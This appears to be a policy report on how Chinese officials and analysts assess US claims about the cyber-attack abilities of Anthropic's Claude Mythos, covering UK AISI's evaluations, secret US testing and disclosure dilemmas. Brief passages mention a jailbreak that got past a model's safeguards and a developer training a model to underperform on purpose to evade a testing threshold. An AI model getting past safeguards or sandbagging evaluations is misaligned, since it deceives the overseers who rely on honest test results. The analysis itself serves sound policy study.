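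A representative of a Chinese think tank later asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, and Anthropic refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, places the exchange at a closed-door Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore. News of the request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but this was their inference, and the think tank could have asked on its own initiative.

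By August, Chinese officials were worried too. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented being denied access to it even for ordinary use. They were reportedly drafting countermeasures in case Washington acted first, such as imposing sanctions or adding American AI companies to a restricted list. Anthropic does not operate in China, so such a penalty would have little effect on it.

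### What the British testers found

UK AISI was the first government body outside the United States and China to check the claim in a substantial way. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

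The other tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks in which the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One is the 32-step attack on a company network that British and American testers later gave to Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

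Mythos Preview did not complete the second range, which centres on the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this does not show the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network.

UK AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The tests may also have understated the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

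In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten in April, and the industrial range in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could account for much of the improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April result on the company-network attack.

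By then the British testers were also running out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of their longest self-contained tasks every time, even under a tight token limit, so the tests could not measure how far its abilities exceeded them.

UK AISI's results support Anthropic's general claim about the model's skill, but they are not a test of the more startling claim that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in software people actually use.

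Beijing hardly sees Britain as neutral. UK AISI publishes tests jointly with CAISI, and it depended on Anthropic for access to the model. But it does not sell Mythos, and it published the model's failure along with its successes. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese analyst gives Anthropic's claim a 20% chance of being true and thinks the company is only twice as likely to make such a claim when it is true as when it is false. The announcement raises the probability to 33%. Confirmation from a tester the analyst fully trusts, and considers nine times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one, would raise it to 82%. If the analyst suspects London of favouring American companies and lowers that ratio to three, the probability still rises to 60%. A partly trusted check can therefore raise the probability more than the original announcement did.

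### Few Chinese readers disputed the capability

Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from the days after the announcement, describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem" and found few observers who loudly doubted the claims, though it is one newsletter's selection, not a survey. The reaction is still surprising because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls on China, and some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI". ChinaTalk's explanation is that Chinese programmers like Anthropic's coding tool and take the rivalry between the two countries for granted.

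An opinion piece in GeekPark, an outlet for entrepreneurs, defended the decision to withhold the model. Its author reasoned that Anthropic had to disclose the threat so that people would act on it, but that releasing the capability could set off a catastrophe. The author added that nobody yet knew whether this judgement was correct.

A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an was more careful about the evidence. He told the technology outlet X.PIN that if everything in Anthropic's technical post was true, half the people in internet security "should just jump into a river", but later said he was exaggerating. He did not think the published flaws would let anyone empty a person's Alipay account. He worried that serious attacks, which had needed skilled people working for months, might now need much less skill, so he thought it made sense to let large companies examine their systems first.

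360, a Beijing cybersecurity firm, accepted the claim most eagerly. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, told the Global Times that an attacker with a tool like Mythos might find hundreds of times as many flaws as before, which would make the defender look like a sieve. Ma's *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案* also quotes him admitting that 360 was not as good as Anthropic at large models. Zhou argued that China had to develop the same ability.

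Zhou had a commercial interest in AI tools for finding flaws. Insurance Journal (2026), citing the research group Natto Thoughts, reported that 360 had announced its own earlier in the year. In June, Zhou presented a rival to Mythos and said that "this kind of powerful weapon" could not be left to others. According to Quartz (2026), 360 claimed that the tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may have been awaiting confirmation. Reuters could not verify the figures, so American readers had much the same difficulty checking 360's claims as Chinese readers had checking Anthropic's.

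Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence agency as minister of state security, gave the clearest official acceptance in September. In a journal of the Cyberspace Administration, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) calls the article a rare official text that lists six dangers of AI. The first danger listed was political, the use of AI to spread rumours and harmful information.

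None of these people had run the model, so they may have had reasons other than the evidence for accepting the claim. Alarm brings customers to Zhou's company and influence to a security ministry. Beijing also has reason to be cautious, because preparing for a cyber weapon that turns out to be weak would waste some money, while dismissing a real one could mean losing control of a power grid. A government can therefore act on a warning it thinks is probably false.

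### Whose danger, and whose remedy

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked think tank, treated Mythos as a shared risk. Its Institute of American Studies published the essay *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) on 13 May, the day President Trump's visit to China began. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay drew on the International AI Safety Report to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue, and cited Mythos as an example. It concluded that only China and the United States could lead an effective response.

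Three weeks later, another CICIR author concluded that China needs AI technology it controls itself. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) accepts that the model can find and exploit flaws on its own and that such models could penetrate finance, energy and defence systems. But Li, who directs the office of CICIR's president, describes the partner programme as an "exclusive AI club" that preserves American leadership. The two texts agree about the capability and the danger but draw different lessons, perhaps partly because the research group was making a case for coexistence during a summit.

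In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that the United States or China could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other. She proposed joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing but did not mention Mythos.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC explained that the serious flaws Mythos had found also put China at risk, because Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software and many of the same operating systems. The analysts wrote that Glasswing's partners could learn of the flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese vendors would have to search for them on their own and stay exposed for longer.

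IDC's analysts probably overstated China's exclusion. Chinese users can normally install repaired open-source software like everyone else, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. The disadvantage for China is mainly delay, and it is greatest for software made in China, which none of the launch partners had an obvious reason to examine.

Commentators suspected Anthropic of a commercial motive. Founder Park, GeekPark's sister publication, imagined Amodei warning that evil organisations would soon have the same power and asking upright companies to pay for Mythos to protect them. "Collecting protection money makes money too," it wrote. More seriously, it worried that less capable laboratories could no longer learn from the best models if companies stopped offering those models to the public. Cyber Zen Heart, a technology account, was milder in a comment ahead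 of Anthropic's expected share sale. It thought the "too strong to make public" story reflected both real concern about safety and a wish to control prices.

A June paper from a Fudan University research centre, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), links Anthropic's safety warnings to its planned share sale. The paper is mainly about a later Anthropic proposal to slow AI development, but it treats Mythos as part of the same effort to build a reputation for safety. Anthropic filed confidentially for the share sale on 1 June, a week after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. The paper points out that when a company warns about a powerful model, it also tells investors that it has one.

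Chinese policy analysts were also more broadly suspicious of American motives. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks, some in China see a pattern in which the United States acquires a strategic technology and then tries to keep others from getting it. The May article *MAD problem* describes a fear, visible in Chinese discussion of Mythos, that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how AI develops.

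People in other countries also complained about the restricted access. Ma cites a South Korean outlet that noted no Korean company was on the list, and reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted affected institutions to have access so that competition would be fair. In April, the programme excluded companies in allied countries as well as in China, which is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic designed it only to contain China.

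### Was the warning exaggerated?

People who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating may mean that the model is less capable than the company claimed, that its capabilities matter less in practice than the alarm implied, or that the company is using a real danger for its own gain. Evidence against one of these charges does little to answer the others.

Anthropic's claim about Mythos's cyber ability has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack.

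Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance at discovering flaws. Recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, though the developers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

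Western security practitioners raised the second charge. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* quotes Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, who called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in the field. A researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was confirming and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said criminals were already attacking successfully without AI.

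These objections concern how much Mythos changed, and the danger could be serious even if they are correct. On 11 May, Google announced that it had detected a major crime group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it widely. Newsweek's *Why the AI Nightmare Is a Dream Come True* (2026) reported that in June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months.

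Americans made much the same charge about motive, so hostility to a rival country cannot be the whole reason that Chinese analysts made it. The Fudan paper quotes Sam Altman, who called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", though as the head of OpenAI, a competitor, he has his own reason to say this. The centre also cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and the researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, but they were mostly criticising the proposed slowdown or Anthropic's earlier lobbying.

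Several kinds of evidence could help separate a sincere warning from marketing. A company that was only marketing would probably avoid outside tests or do badly in them. Anthropic let UK AISI test the model, and the results were mostly impressive. A sincere company should also be willing to lose money. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company could not have served many customers anyway. GeekPark reported that Claude had a large outage on the day of the announcement, and Reuters reported that the model's demand for computing power limited who could use it.

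Later events fit the commercial theory only in part. Cyber Zen Heart had expected Mythos's price to become the standard for models of its class, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. In June, Anthropic also began selling Claude Fable, a version with safeguards against dangerous uses. A company worried about misuse would do this, but a company that had only wanted publicity could have done the same.

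The containment theory has gained some support since April. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and Fudan researchers list NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the members, so the programme had begun to look more like an alliance. The US government also cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models for part of June. The Fudan researchers cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, a Chinese official could believe everything Anthropic said about the model and still consider the company part of the danger.

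On this evidence, Anthropic's warning about exploit development was true, though Mythos was not as far ahead of other models as the alarm suggested. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, but a company can profit from a true warning, so a Chinese official deciding whether to protect a hospital network does not need to know what they were.

### A model that Beijing cannot test

The Chinese government was among those most worried about Mythos and had almost no way to measure its abilities. Without access to the model, a Chinese laboratory could not repeat UK AISI's tests, try the model against well-defended networks or find out how often it fails. It could study the flaws Mythos had found after developers repaired them publicly, but Geopolitechs reported in May that most were still unrepaired or temporarily secret. Studying a repaired flaw also does not show how much human help the model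 needed to find it.

Chinese readers also could not be sure which version of Mythos Preview a result described, because the versions shared a name. Readers could therefore draw different conclusions from accurate results. Epoch AI found that some commentators had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version that was about as good at cyber tasks, rather than the much stronger version Anthropic gave its partners. UK AISI's April results were for an earlier version, and its May results were for the stronger one.

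Giving Beijing access would have solved these problems but created others. Testing how well a model finds software flaws reveals those flaws to the tester. A Chinese institute with unrestricted access could use the model to find flaws in Chinese software to defend it, and in American software to attack it. It could also collect the model's answers to train a Chinese model. American officials had a specific reason to fear this, because Amodei had already accused Alibaba's Qwen team of training on Claude's outputs, according to The Next Web.

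American officials could infer very little about China's intentions from the request in Singapore. A government that wanted to protect its hospitals was about as likely to ask for Mythos as one that wanted to copy it or use it as a weapon, so the request left officials with the suspicions they already had. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists anxiety about Chinese access among the forces behind American policy, along with "a lack of clarity over what the technology can actually do". That uncertainty gave officials more reason to refuse.

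A narrower request from China would have been easier to believe, such as asking Anthropic to run the model on a few Chinese software products and report the flaws privately to their makers. This would have helped Chinese defenders without giving China the model, but Chinese companies would have had to let an American company look for weaknesses in their products. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts already worry that joint evaluations could be used to collect intelligence.

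Since July, Chinese testers have been able to download Kimi K3 and study a less capable attacker than Mythos Preview themselves. K3 has also completed UK AISI's test attack on a company network, though less often than Mythos Preview did. A Beijing laboratory could run K3 against networks with active defenders, which UK AISI had not done when it tested Mythos. The results could not confirm Anthropic's figures, but they would give Chinese officials their own evidence about how much such models threaten Chinese networks.

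## Secret testing under the June 2026 executive order

Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, President Trump ordered the US government to set up secret tests for models of that kind. Chinese readers already had no access to the strongest American models. Now they also can't see the test tasks, the scores or the threshold the government uses to judge those models, so they have to infer the results from leaks and the government's actions.

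### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The process does not cover biology or loss of control.

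The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive government networks and spies on foreign ones, sets the threshold. The director must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. NIST, the parent of CAISI, helps design the process, but the director does not have to consult it on the threshold. An intelligence agency therefore now makes the main judgement, which used to belong to a civilian standards body that publishes reports.

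The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen their defences. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for a fairly thorough test, since CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2.

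Trump ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. He allowed agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but did not require them to publish anything.

### A framework known from leaks

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials briefed the leading companies the next day, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about that meeting.

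Three such people told POLITICO that the vetting would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

Two Chinese outlets reported the exemption differently on the same day. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models would not need American safety tests. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the White House had excluded American open-weight models. Both reports could be right if the exemption covers all open-weight models, but neither outlet could check the text. Xinhua added that an exempt model might still face review later if its abilities improved sharply, and that companies and the White House might disagree about which closed models were advanced enough to qualify.

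Washington loses little information about Chinese models through the exemption, because CAISI can download them after release and Chinese companies were unlikely to give the NSA a model a month early. The exemption also weakens any Chinese complaint that the framework is meant to keep Chinese models out of the American market. But it means the government's most demanding cyber tests may never produce a result for a Chinese model, so Beijing cannot see whether the NSA would judge Kimi by the same standard as Claude.

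Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they contained almost no information, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

On 30 October the government refused to release 30 further records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite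 a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to see why the government needs to withhold all seven pages of a voluntary scheme it has already described to the companies. Before the autumn talks between the two governments, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post asking Washington to disclose "the purposes, scope, and rules" of its mechanisms for identifying dangerous models and to accept third-party audits of American companies, as translated in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank considers these demands mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require audits from 2028. That assessment is too generous, because the rules were secret when CCTV asked for them and the government was still withholding them two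 months later.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), published a week after the order, relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and later an item on GLM-5.3, so if the instruction covered Chinese models, it did not last.

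In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor published the results of tests it ran jointly with Britain on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since June 2026, CAISI appears to have published no separate assessment of a leading American model, although its July reports include American scores for comparison. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The quoted claim is too broad if it covers July, when CAISI published those reports, but it may be accurate for the autumn.

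On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the guide, using "SI" for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. A Chinese laboratory could learn from the guide how American testers think a study should work, but it contains no assessment of any model.

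So the pause seems to apply only to American models. To a reader in Beijing, the centre appears to report only Chinese models' faults. The Associated Press story adds to that impression, because two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the findings. The centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so a shortage of staff could explain part of the silence.

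### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the letter required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

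The government never published its evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave its account. He said a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and they were also present in other public models, including GPT-5.5.

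Publishing a few prompts and answers, with the dangerous parts removed, might have settled much of this disagreement. Outsiders had only two summaries, both from parties with something to gain. They could not test Fable themselves because the remedy had been to remove the model.

The letter was also secret. Just Security points out that the government does not make such letters public, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein, writing three days later, had to infer the legal basis, which was probably the Export Administration Regulations. About two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again to let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Tech Policy Press found that this second letter did little to explain why the government had used export controls at all.

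Beijing could still treat the action as some evidence of risk, because a government that boasts of American leadership in AI had pulled two leading American products, hurting an American company and confidence in the whole industry. But the administration was also feuding with Anthropic, which gave it another possible motive. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

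In a hypothetical example, a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that Fable gives ordinary users a working cyber weapon. If Washington would issue such a letter in 50% of cases where the danger was real and 10% of cases where it was not, the letter raises the official's estimate to 56%. If the feud would have led Washington to issue the letter in 30% of the harmless cases instead, the estimate rises only to 29%. The official would not have had to guess Washington's motive if a transcript had been published.

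The letter also made the later framework look less voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework and the export controls together amount to a licensing system. If companies now expect trouble when they ignore the government's concerns, Beijing can infer from the release of an American model that the NSA found nothing bad enough to stop it. This is weak reassurance, because nobody abroad knows how bad a finding would have to be to stop a release.

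### Nuclear tests since 2024

Classified testing of AI models began well before the June order. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where the agency's specialists checked whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

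There were strong reasons for secrecy, because a question about weapon design can reveal which detail matters even if the model answers it wrongly. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the test results and that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

The two organisations did release some of their work in August 2025, when Anthropic described a filter they had developed together to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that was safe to share. In a test on more than 300 artificial questions, the filter caught about 95% of those about weapons and raised no false alarms. Anthropic offered the method to other developers.

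These figures describe the filter, but they don't show whether Claude could have helped with a bomb in the first place. A Chinese official would learn that American experts considered the risk worth two years of work, but not whether they found a real danger or were only being careful. The official may not mind much. China has nuclear weapons and doesn't want them to spread, so it has good reason to prefer that the questions stay secret.

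### The disclosure dilemma

Political scientists have studied the same problem in arms control. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a government that has discovered another state breaking an international rule. To persuade others, the government has to show how it knows. But a satellite photograph reveals how sharp the camera is, and an intercepted message reveals which line is tapped. The government can publish the evidence and risk losing the source, or keep quiet and let the violation continue. Carnegie and Carson call this the disclosure dilemma.

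Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can make it easier for governments to share secret evidence by keeping it confidential. A government shows its evidence to the organisation's staff, who check it against what they already know and announce a conclusion without revealing the source. Carnegie and Carson found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other things changed in the same years, including the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, so better protection may not explain the whole effect.

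The North Korean case is a good example of such sharing. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors pointed to several. The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs of two sites that North Korea seemed to be hiding. In February 1993 the agency's board, which included China, saw the photographs in a closed meeting and called on North Korea to let inspectors into the sites.

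The photographs were persuasive partly because the IAEA had its own measurements, which did not depend on American honesty. Even so, China opposed the proposed remedy, voting in April against referring North Korea to the UN Security Council.

Secret evidence has also misled governments. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main source was an Iraqi defector who later admitted he had made them up. German intelligence had questioned him but did not let American officials do so before the war, so they could not test his story directly. Many governments have been warier of American intelligence since.

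Carnegie and Carson's solution also has a weakness. The state with the best intelligence chooses what to share, so it gains influence over what the organisation investigates. An AI testing body that relied on American intelligence would mostly learn about the models the US government wanted it to worry about, so it would need to be able to run its own tests.

### What a published AI test would reveal

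A cyber test can reveal the tester's own capabilities. Suppose the NSA asks a model to break into a particular type of router through a flaw the manufacturer does not know about. Publishing the task would show that the NSA knows about the flaw and would let criminals use it. Even a description of the task could reveal which systems the agency can already enter.

If the threshold were published, a company that wanted to avoid a month of government access could train its model to underperform on purpose, just enough to score below it. A rival laboratory would also learn which skill the NSA considers decisive. Keeping the threshold secret also causes a problem within the United States, because a company that wants to comply cannot tell whether its model meets it.

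The dilemma is much milder for Chinese open-weight models, since Beijing already has them. When CAISI reports on GLM-5.2, it mainly has to protect its private test questions. When it reports on an unreleased American model, it may also reveal a trade secret, a weakness in the safeguards or a weapon that the US government hopes to use. So there is an innocent explanation for publishing about Chinese models and staying silent about American ones. But a government that wanted only to embarrass its rival would do the same, so Beijing can't tell from the pattern of publications which motive the US has.

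### Chinese secrecy

Chinese law gives testers at least as much reason to withhold their results. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as in defence and diplomacy. It also protects "work secrets", a loose category of information that is not a state secret but could do harm if released. A researcher at a state laboratory who finds that a Chinese model can attack power stations would have trouble knowing whether it was legal to publish the result, and would risk little by withholding it.

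China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities are more specific. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. If a Beijing laboratory used Kimi K3 to find a flaw in a Chinese router, it could not send the details to CAISI or UK AISI to prove what the model can do.

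There is some evidence that secrecy has distorted Chinese security data. Recorded Future, an American security company, reported in 2017 that a vulnerability database linked to the Ministry of State Security was slow to publish flaws that Chinese hackers were using. In 2018 it reported that the database's operators had changed the publication dates of nearly all the late entries it had identified. The company sells its services to Western governments, but readers who had saved the old pages could check the dates. The NSA also withholds some of the flaws it finds, but changing the record afterwards is worse.

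No Chinese security agency appears to have published a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities. The detailed Chinese results come from civilian bodies such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, offered no measurements when he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats. Americans who want evidence from him should also want it from Sacks, because no published test supported Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon.

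Outsiders can challenge government secrecy more easily in the United States than in China. A lawsuit revealed the title, date and length (seven pages) of the American framework, and members of Congress publicly asked about the missing reports. China also has disclosure rules, but they exempt state secrets, and it has no opposition party to ask questions. If the Ministry of State Security has a similar document, foreigners probably don't know about it.

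### What could be published safely

There is a strong case for classifying test tasks still in use, working attack code and weaknesses in safeguards that developers have not yet fixed. Publishing these would spoil the tests and immediately help attackers. Confidentiality also encourages companies to hand over unreleased models, which a government could hardly test otherwise.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for everything else. Besides reducing foreign trust, secrecy makes errors harder to find. Shanghai AI Laboratory printed two different hacking scores for the same model, and readers noticed because the laboratory had published its report. If the NSA made the same mistake, only a few people with security clearances could catch it.

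A government could release the following without giving away a task:

- The name and version of the model, the dates of the test, and whether the developer had switched off its safeguards.
- The type of task, the number of attempts and the computing budget.
- The result as a range, with an earlier model and a human expert for comparison.
- The threshold in words, such as "can enter a defended company network without help", with the exact score kept back.
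- Old tasks, once the manufacturers have fixed the flaws and testers no longer use them.
- A yearly count of the models tested and of those above the threshold.

Most of this has precedents. UK AISI published Mythos Preview's success rate, average progress and computing budget on a simulated network without giving readers the means to attack a real one. Publishing a range would still show Beijing roughly how good American models are at hacking. Some officials would consider that too much to disclose, but UK AISI has already disclosed it for several models, and companies advertise it.

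The yearly count would do the most to reduce suspicion of bias if the government promised it in advance and included American models. An agency that chooses when to publish can hide any embarrassing result. Readers in Beijing would still have to trust the numbers unless the testers used cryptographic methods that let outsiders check a result without seeing the test questions.

Private auditors might publish some of this information before the government does. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. But a foreign government could not use the findings of an auditor that reports only to the White House or to the company that pays it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in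 Congress that would create a regulator with its own testing regime and the power to block dangerous models.

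## International joint testing without China

Governments still do some AI testing jointly and publish the results. Since November 2024 the United States has belonged to a network of national AI institutes whose members test the same models and compare their scores. China is not a member.

*UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) describes the founding meeting of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's ten members, which have not changed, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agenda covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment.

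In December 2025, after a meeting hosted by CAISI in San Diego, the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network now concentrates on the science of testing. Two months after the meeting, NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the network's discussions went on.

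### Why China is not a member

When the network began, China had no comparable institute to send. CnAISDA, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, started in February 2025, three months after the San Francisco meeting. The lack of a suitable body can therefore explain why China was absent at the founding, but not why it has stayed out since.

CnAISDA's loose structure should not disqualify it from the network either. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that Canada and France, which both belong to the network, also built their institutes by bringing together existing organisations.

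It is unclear whether China has since applied or whether the members have refused it. Both governments' general positions suggest obstacles. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate, notes that the Trump administration tells agencies in its AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Singer and colleagues write that China has traditionally preferred to work through the United Nations, but they see CnAISDA as a sign that it will now also talk in other forums.

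### One model, three institutes

In the members' first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B, and their experts met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says the members chose public benchmarks they knew were probably too easy because they wanted to learn about the testing process, not the model.

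| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but Singapore counted almost three times as many wrong answers. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much reasoning they allowed. After the correction, the Singapore and United States scores were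 0.2 points apart.

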